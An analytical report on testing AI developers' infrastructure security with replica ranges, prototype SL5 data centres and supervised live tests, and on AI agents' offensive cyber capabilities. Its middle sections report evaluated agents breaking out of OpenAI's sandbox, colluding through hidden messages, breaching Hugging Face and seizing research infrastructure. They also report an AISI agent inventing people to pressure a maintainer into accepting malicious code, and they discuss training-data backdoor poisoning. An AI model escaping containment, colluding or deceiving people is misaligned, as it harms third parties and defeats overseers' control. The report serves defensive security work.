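At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. But every run attacked the same network, so a single serious mistake in its design could explain all 12 successes. The result shows that a carefully designed network can fail, but not what share of such networks would.

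| Feature of the test | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| No planted way in | Makes success more relevant, because real companies don't arrange their flaws in a solvable order |
| No defenders | Makes companies look easier to attack than they are if somebody would notice and respond |
| Extra access from a set-up error | Leaves one part of the attack untested |
| Safeguards switched off | Measures what the model can do, not what an ordinary user can get it to do |
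| Newly built network | May make companies look harder to attack, because it lacks years of forgotten accounts and machines |

The most serious limitation is that the runs had no defenders. An agent could scan every machine and try passwords at full speed without risking detection, so the runs don't show how soon a security team would have stopped it. Defenders might still have missed a five-hour attack, which could be over before the morning shift, and the Pentagon's red teams often went unnoticed for much longer than that.

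Hiding may also be where newer models have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Yet only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy. A range without defenders may therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is to a well-monitored company. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The two evaluators may define a hardened target differently, and the extra access on Zero Energy may have helped the model there.

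The error effectively gave the models that extra access, so the successes don't show that the models could have obtained it themselves. It also made the range differ from the design reviewers had approved.

Switching off the safeguards makes the result less relevant to attackers who use the public version of the model, but it still applies to a thief who has stolen the weights and can remove the safeguards. Other attackers may only have to wait for similar open-weight models, which anyone can download. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in capability.

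### People and agents on one live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search for flaws in a large university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and testers could reach five of those sections only through a private connection. Every tester received an account with a student's permissions.

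The researchers paid each professional $2,000 for up to ten hours of work spread over four days. They also tested six existing agents, but two refused the task and one stalled before finding anything. They ran two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

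Each valid finding earned points for the difficulty of detecting the flaw (D), the difficulty of exploiting it (E) and its severity (W), which ranged from 1 to 8:

- if the tester exploited the flaw: D + E + W
- if the tester only confirmed it: D − 0.2 × E + W

A tester who went on to exploit a flaw therefore gained 1.2 × E points. This rewards skill, but it also encourages testers to take more risk on a network that people depend on. A developer testing a live cluster could give full marks for copying a marker file, similar to the flags used in the European tests.

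| Tester | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
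| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

One version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The models ARTEMIS used are now more than a year old, so the comparison probably understates what agents can do for the same money today.

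The study also contains a rare comparison between an artificial test and a live network. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler system. On the university network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. The puzzle scores showed little difference between the two systems because they did not reflect the value of planning and keeping track of many leads. Each system ran only once on the live network, so the size of the gap there is uncertain.

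Old equipment also affected the results. Six professionals found a flaw in one server's baseboard management controller. An older controller had the same flaw, but the professionals all missed it because their browsers would not open its outdated web page. Both versions of ARTEMIS found it from the command line. A newly built range would probably not have included such an old controller.

ARTEMIS did worse where it needed a graphical interface. Eight professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a remote console, while ARTEMIS reported minor flaws in the console and moved on. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, which suggests it had trouble noticing the flaws rather than exploiting them.

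Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws, but nobody found more than 13 of them, or 27%. Most of the rest were each found by only one or two people. One tester's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence of security, even on the real network. Unlike a test in a range, the study also directly improved security, because the university fixed every flaw before the researchers published their results. But those repairs changed the network, so Lin and colleagues hope to build replicas for longer, repeatable tests.

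### Two layers of human supervision

The researchers worried that an agent might damage the university's systems or be manipulated by something on the network. A computer science student on the research team, trained by the university's IT department, therefore watched each agent's actions as they happened, while someone from the IT department monitored the network's logs and equipment. The students could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting that machine's connection.

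No agent left the permitted area or did anything unsafe. That is encouraging, but only five agents got far enough to submit findings. Even if each had an independent 45% chance of causing an accident, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the five did.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. So although the machines and their flaws were real, the study can't show whether the university would have caught an agent. Neither this study nor the test on AISI's range supports a claim that agents can evade a working security team.

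Constant supervision is practical for a few agents, although ARTEMIS already ran up to eight models at once. Its price of $59 an hour doesn't include the people watching. OpenAI could not have staffed constant supervision for its July 2026 evaluations, which launched tens of thousands of agents.

### How agents got out of OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards and put the models in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet connection. But the agents shared a package store, an internal server they could install software from. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs and evaluations had been misusing this server since the spring, at first to leave messages for one another.

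| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package store | An internal team observed some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store and scanned the network | Staff investigated an alert but advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
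| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked another company | OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and begin rebuilding the cluster |

The repair in early July failed less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, when agents reached the internet through it again. They later exploited another previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using login details that people had accidentally published. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

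METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the evaluation would score them. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The figures may therefore be wrong, but METR and OpenAI agree on the basic events.

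METR did not investigate the attack on OpenAI's own computers, so the public account comes mostly from OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine outside their sandbox and moved on to others. In a separate test that day, another unreleased model found secret keys earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Agents gained control of a cluster and access to credentials for several internal services. They also opened connections that may have exposed some of the research infrastructure to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud.

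The incident began as a routine test on a supposedly isolated system, but the affected environment supported training as well as evaluation. Because of it, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it on 25 July. A developer that runs its range beside its training cluster, with shared services or credentials, takes the same risk. The leftover keys are another reason to disable a red team's backdoors immediately after a test, as advised earlier.

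### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package store from the environment and restricted outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and adding tripwires and automatic checks that regularly test its controls.

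OpenAI also now uses software to examine models' written reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. The software can page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also reached staff in June, and they let the evaluation continue. The rule about pausing could therefore matter more than the monitoring, if staff follow it even when a pause would delay important work. A developer could check whether they would with an unannounced drill, as European banks do to test their defenders.

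### An evaluation with the internet left on

In AISI's own incident in July 2026, agents reached the internet without any barrier failing, because the institute had deliberately given them access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

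In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that the outcome had sometimes depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through general network monitoring. The team then stopped every run within an hour.

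AISI now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during an evaluation. AISI linked its case to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, and warned that capable agents can cause harm during internal research even if nobody misuses a public model.

Both organisations found that difficult or impossible tasks made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

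Zero Energy is more informative than earlier ranges because its designers didn't plant a way in, but for the same reason they couldn't guarantee that a solution existed. Breaking into a perfectly secure replica of a training cluster would be impossible. The better a developer's defences are, the more reason an agent has to look for a way around the test, so the most secure replicas should have the strongest barriers around them.

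### Testing the separation

OpenAI and its staff believed they had isolated the agents, and later that they had repaired the isolation. Both beliefs needed testing. A developer can set up a server outside the range to stand in for the rest of the world, place a marker file on it, and ask a red team or an agent to retrieve the file. During the first trials, engineers should physically disconnect everything beyond that server so that a failure does no damage. The test should cover every shared service, including software stores, login systems, logging and storage.

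A few clean trials are not enough if the developer plans to run a large evaluation. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out. A trial with 122 agents has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of an escape is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need almost 30,000 trials without one. At $168 each, the trials would cost about $5 million.

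Showing that the chance of failure is very low costs much less with two barriers, provided they fail independently. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The developer can test them separately by starting half the agents beyond the inner barrier. Showing that one barrier's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing both takes about 600 trials and costs roughly $100,000. The combined result is slightly less certain because either estimate could be wrong.

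The calculation fails if one flaw defeats both barriers. One such flaw is a package store that agents can use from inside the sandbox and that can itself reach the internet. Agents that share discoveries are not independent either, because one agent's success can let hundreds of others escape. Before relying on any number of clean trials, engineers should therefore look for services and credentials that both barriers depend on.

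GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every completed run, so the network would have looked secure if AISI had checked it only with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer should test a range's separation with the most capable model it intends to put inside, with the same safeguards switched off, and include some tasks that have no solution. It should repeat the test for each new model and after each repair.

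### What isolation costs

Some attacks can't be studied in a range that is cut off from the internet. Agents that can't download a tool or look up a newly published flaw may fail where a real attacker would succeed, and the developer could then underestimate the danger. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason.

The National Cyber Range deals with this by building an imitation internet. A developer could do something similar for its own range, although each substitute leaves something out.

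| What the outside connection provides | Substitute inside the range | What the test still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and software packages | A fixed collection, copied in before the test | Tools that nobody thought to include |
| Information about known flaws | A recent copy of public databases | Flaws published since then |
| Suppliers and cloud services | Imitation services with test accounts | Mistakes in the real services |
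| People whom an attacker could deceive | Staff who have agreed to play a role | How people behave when they don't expect an attack |

Copying in tools and public information is fairly easy and removes much of the need for a live connection. If an agent asks for a missing tool, staff can inspect it and add it before the next run. This slows the evaluation but gives a person the chance to notice a strange request.

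A live internet connection is a poor way to make up for the weakness of the other substitutes, because it exposes strangers to the agents without their consent and still doesn't include the developer's own defenders. To study its defenders, the developer needs a supervised test on its live cluster, with a small number of agents, a short list of permitted targets and people who can stop the agents. The university study shows that such a test is feasible, at least with the agents of 2025.

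Developers could therefore test AI agents by default in a range with no outside connections, whether it is a virtual network or a prototype data centre. They can restore individual connections that a test needs, after checking that agents can't use them to reach anything else. Developers can rerun an evaluation with better tools if it underestimates an agent, but they may lose the model they were trying to protect if an evaluation lets an agent into the training cluster.

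## Replica training pipelines and prototype data centres for AI developers

Two proposals would apply these methods directly to AI developers. In one, government teams would break into developers' systems while private firms tried to corrupt models on replicas. In the other, a non-profit group is working with AI companies on a prototype data centre meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published test results from either.

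### Separate teams for the break-in and the tampering

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) deals mainly with tampering, such as making a coding model insert security flaws only when it recognises an American company's code.

These attacks usually have two stages, in which the attacker gets into the developer's systems and then uses that access to interfere with training. Ordinary red teams are good at breaking in but rarely know how to corrupt a model, while specialists in machine learning security may lack the skills of state hackers. The paper therefore recommends that the US government organise a separate exercise for each stage.

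| | Break-in exercise | Tampering exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Teams from intelligence agencies | Specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI or Trail of Bits |
| Goal | Reach training data, clusters or development pipelines | Weaken a model or plant hidden behaviour in it |
| Starting access | Testers have to gain it | Granted, at various levels |
| Place | Not stated | Isolated clusters, replica training pipelines and representative checkpoints |

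Banerjee and Aarne would keep the tampering exercise away from live systems because an attack on a real training run could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They acknowledge that this makes the exercise less realistic and aren't sure it would be realistic enough.

They probably expect the break-in exercise to take place on live systems, because it is meant to show whether intruders could reach the real data and clusters. The US government already runs such tests for other organisations. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one in which a red team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent about three months testing a critical infrastructure organisation at its request. In such tests, the team first tries to stay hidden, then tries to provoke a response. A developer could use the second phase to find out how conspicuous an intruder has to be before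 anyone reacts.

Splitting the work makes it easier to find testers, but the specialist firm would have to start with exactly the access that the intelligence team obtained, as when a live test continues on a range. If the intelligence team could change training data but the firm corrupted a model by editing a checkpoint, nobody would have demonstrated a complete attack.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the testing firm start with full access to the replica, knowledge of its defences and plenty of time, then lose some of these advantages in each later round. This would show how strong the defences have to be before defenders can detect and block an attack. European banks give testers little at first and help them only if they get stuck. That approach is better for estimating what a real attacker could achieve, but Banerjee and Aarne's is more useful for deciding which defences to buy.

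The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne, who cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent, propose classifying the results and sharing only anonymised lessons. That would hide the flaws from attackers, but outsiders couldn't check whether the replicas were realistic.

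### Poison that may not survive training

Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in a shorter stage called post-training, which may happen to remove the effects of the poisoned data. Testers therefore can't tell whether their attack worked until both stages are complete. If it worked on a real training run and the developer couldn't undo it, the developer might have to start the run again, which Banerjee and Aarne call "financially catastrophic".

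A developer can still test parts of this attack. The cheapest part is the filter that screens training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase activates. If a filter catches a share *c* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant

250 / (1 − *c*)

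A filter that catches 99% of planted documents raises the number an attacker needs to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000. Those 250,000 documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens that the paper assumes for a very large model. Some attackers could plant this many documents on public websites without breaking into anything.

Testers can measure *c* on a copy of the filter without training a model. If the filter catches all 2,995 planted documents, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of documents of that kind, though it may miss other kinds. Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A strict filter also discards a lot of good data, so testers should count its false alarms.

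To find out whether poison survives post-training, a developer could put small models through both stages. The 250 documents worked on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per parameter per token. With 20 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model needs

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

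If a B200 accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, this takes about 5,600 accelerator-hours, or $54,000 at the earlier price. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 148,000 times as much computing.

Small models may give false reassurance, though. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. A developer therefore has good reason to worry about a large model if poison survives in a small one, but learns much less about the large model if it doesn't.

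A developer could also copy a checkpoint from the real run, train the copy on poisoned data and then put it through post-training. Extra training equal to 1% of a 90-day run on 100,000 B200s would cost about $21 million. This tests a model of the right size without touching the original, but only for poison that arrives late in training. The model might retain the effects of late poison better than those of early poison, so the test could exaggerate the danger. For most developers, filter tests and small models would be a better use of money.

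### A data centre built to be attacked

The prototype data centre comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wrote the draft SL5 standard with help from about 100 specialists, including security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months, and lists prototypes of cluster-scale security measures among the group's planned products.

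MATS, a programme that pairs researchers with mentors, describes the project in an undated call for applicants. The group was then prototyping "mock" SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, and planned to build one that year. Its researchers would:

- physically test the building's components
- set up the air gap and measure how it affects researchers' productivity
- develop methods, equipment and standards for red teams at the SL5 level

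The description omits the companies' names and the prototype's size, and the group doesn't seem to have publicly announced that the prototype is finished. NIST (2026) put the standard on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centres, alongside a RAND standard for SL3.

This prototype differs from the other replicas because the live system it represents doesn't exist yet. A successful attack would reveal a design flaw while it is still cheap to fix, but a failed attack would provide almost no evidence about the security of the clusters that developers use today. Finding flaws early is particularly valuable in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop, so developers can't wait until the chips are on sale to ask for them.

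RAND has proposed a simpler facility for inference, which means running finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could build one to the SL5 standard with proven technology, and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. According to IFP, a US think tank, RAND puts the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. IFP wants the US government to prototype an SL4 or SL5 cluster in a government facility, partly so that evaluators can test dangerous models with less risk of the models escaping.

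A secure inference centre would be useful, but it wouldn't show that secure training is practical. RAND's design relies on fixed software and limited connections, while researchers training a model constantly change their code and bring in new data.

### Testing the limit on outbound data

Under the draft standard, training runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The model weights stay in weight enclaves, smaller sections of the network that run only code staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers' experiments run outside the enclaves. Hardware limits how quickly data can leave an enclave, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need an impractically long time to copy the weights.

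The draft doesn't set the limit, but its approximate size is easy to work out:

limit = size of the weights / time the theft should take

With a limit on outgoing data of about 32 kilobytes a second (a quarter of a megabit), a terabyte of weights would take a year to send out. At roughly four bytes per token, that limit allows about 8,000 tokens of text a second, which is the full output of about 160 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July 2026 evaluations, so a limit this strict could get in the way of research. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size and finish in three months.

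Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output before it leaves, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. A prototype could show whether this is enough. Researchers would do their normal work in it while engineers measured how much data had to cross the boundary. If the limit makes work too slow, people will look for ways around it, so productivity measurements are also evidence about security.

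The limit is easy to test. At 32 kilobytes a second, only 114 megabytes should leave in an hour, so testers can send dummy data as fast as possible and see whether more gets out. They don't need a full-sized model or thousands of accelerators. It is harder to find every other way data could leave, such as through a maintenance port or on a portable drive. The standard calls for regular tests of this kind but lets each organisation decide how often to run them.

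### Other features a prototype could test

| Feature in the draft standard | Possible test | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Try to reach an outside server from every machine and port | Whether staff add a forbidden connection later |
| Signed code only | Submit an unsigned program, then try to leak data by combining approved ones | Whether reviewers would approve malicious code when a deadline is close |
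| Accelerators that protect their own memory | Take control of the host server and try to read the weights | Whether every chip matches the ones tested |
| Staging area for outside data | Submit files with known kinds of poison | How it handles new kinds |
| Two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites | Compromise one and try to read the traffic | Whether both share a flaw |
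| Entrances and shielded walls | Follow an employee through a door; measure radio signals outside | Techniques known only to intelligence agencies |

An attacker who controls the order in which approved programs run could use them together to leak the weights, even though each program might be harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators can't prevent this. As possible solutions, they mention making the chip's firmware enforce an approved order or merging operations into larger units that engineers have checked. It isn't clear that either would work for ordinary training, but a prototype with a few real accelerators could help settle the question.

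The draft also asks developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, checking, for instance, that the host server can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Any working sample should reveal a design flaw, but it probably won't reveal tampering with a few individual chips. If somebody had altered 10 chips out of 100,000, a random sample of 299 would have a 3% chance of including one. Developers need other protection against such tampering, including physical inspection and control over shipping.

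Under the draft, the company's own head of security or site security manager would accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. The Pentagon's rules for replicas, by contrast, leave accreditation to a separate agency.

### Copying an existing cluster

A developer that wants to test its current cluster needs a copy of that cluster rather than a prototype of a future one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), adapts the earlier four-zone description of scientific computing systems to AI data centres. It leaves staff, buildings, power and cooling to other work. It also gives no instructions for building replicas, so the methods in the next table are suggestions based on the draft and the earlier cases.

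| Layer | Cheapest useful copy | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The same login software, with the live accounts and permissions but new passwords | Open sessions and connections to outside services |
| Scheduler | The same version, with small programs posing as most of the nodes | Faults that appear only under heavy load |
| Storage | The same software and permissions, with dummy files | Real speeds, and secrets in forgotten files |
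| Network | Emulated switches with the live settings | Direct memory access and congestion |
| Firmware | One real machine of each model and firmware version | Tampering with individual machines |
| Monitoring | The same alert rules, fed with recorded logs | Normal background activity and the full volume of data |
| Staff | Visits from the real defenders | Their behaviour when they don't expect an attack |

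Access rules, the scheduler and storage permissions are mostly software, so a few ordinary servers may be enough to reproduce them. These layers also matter most in the stolen-credential attack described earlier. But a replica based on a scientific computing system would lack some of an AI data centre's entry points. Guo and Tomlinson note that an AI data centre may have a gateway that passes outside requests to its models, and that its storage often exchanges data with external systems. If the live cluster has these connections, the replica needs them too, linked to test services.

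A replica's storage can be much smaller than the original's if testers only want to know who can open or delete a file. To measure how long a theft or recovery takes, they need the same kind of hardware and realistic file sizes. Guo and Tomlinson describe several layers of storage in AI data centres, from drives inside the servers to large object stores, which keep data as labelled units instead of files in folders. If a replica has only one of these layers, testers could miss a copy of the weights cached in another layer for faster access.

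The network is harder to copy cheaply. Emulated switches can show whether the firewall rules allow a path from a login server to the checkpoint storage, but not whether an intruder could exploit the hardware that lets one node read another's memory directly. AI clusters often use one kind of connection within a rack and another between racks, so testers need at least two real racks to include both. IFP puts a rack-scale system at over $3 million, so two would cost more than $6 million.

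One server may be enough to test firmware. IFP says an advanced one can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Testers could use it to check for a weakness that Guo and Tomlinson describe, in which an accelerator doesn't clear its memory between jobs. They would write a recognisable pattern into memory, end the job and see whether the next user can read it. They could also attack the management controller, which can change the server's start-up settings and install firmware. If the live cluster has several firmware versions, each needs its own test.

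IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for prototyping technology that verifies how companies use AI chips would cost tens of millions of dollars. A security replica would need similar hardware. The expense is large for a single test but easier to justify for a replica that a developer uses every week, since a full-day outage on 100,000 B200s would cost $22.8 million.

### Monitoring a replica that is too quiet

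Because a small replica rarely breaks down, it makes attacks look easier to detect than they would be on a live cluster. At Llama 3's failure rate, a replica with 64 accelerators would stop unexpectedly about every 33 days, while a cluster of 100,000 would do so every 30 minutes. An analyst could reasonably treat any crashed job on the replica as suspicious, but an attack that crashes a job on the live cluster would be hidden among dozens of ordinary failures a day.

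Engineers can reduce this problem by adding simulated hardware failures, restarts and logins at the rate they occur on the live cluster. They could then mix in a few malicious events and see which ones the software reports.

Testers could also try out some staff procedures on a replica, such as the SL5 draft's two-person rule for sensitive operations. They could give one of the two people a false but plausible reason to approve a transfer and see whether the other objects. The result would be more convincing if they ran the test on the live cluster, without warning and with a dummy file.

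### Digital twins and training simulators

Engineers can also copy parts of a data centre entirely in software. NVIDIA's DSX Air simulates data centre networks. *NVIDIA DSX Air*, a set of personal notes by encryptedguru, describes using the simulator to test network changes before making them on live equipment. NetPilot, a company that sells network-testing software, says the emulators ContainerLab, EVE-NG and GNS3 can run on a company's own hardware without an internet connection. This helps in a security test, because an attacker could use an accurate model of a cluster's network to find their way around the real one.

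A network model can show, for example, whether a new firewall rule opens a route to the storage system. It would also need to include accounts, permissions and the places where passwords are stored to show what an attacker could do with a stolen credential. A simulator that predicts training speed could omit these and include only details such as chip speed, network delays and how often parts fail. It might estimate how much time a run would lose if an attacker disabled 500 machines, but it could not show whether the attacker could reach them.

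Before relying on a twin, a developer can check whether it reproduces attack routes already found on the live cluster. Suppose a red team got from an engineer's account to the scheduler through an old script. If the twin doesn't show that route, it is missing something that matters to attackers. Engineers should find out what is missing and look for similar gaps, because adding the one script would fix only the known case. A twin that passes several such checks would be useful for choosing targets for a live test, even if it isn't accurate enough to replace one.

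### What developers disclose

Developers sometimes let outsiders test part of their security. Anthropic allowed a red team exercise on its internal monitoring systems, and METR (2026) later published some of the findings. A test of monitoring may show whether anyone would notice an outsider trying to steal the weights, but not whether the theft would succeed. OpenAI's account of its July 2026 incident gives much more detail about its research infrastructure, but it describes an accident rather than a planned test.

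When a developer reports a test of its infrastructure, readers need to know where it took place. "Our red team failed to obtain the weights" could refer to six weeks on the live cluster or two days on a replica with no defenders. Without revealing any flaw, a developer could state whether the test ran on a live cluster or a replica, how long it lasted, what access the testers started with and whether the defenders knew about it.
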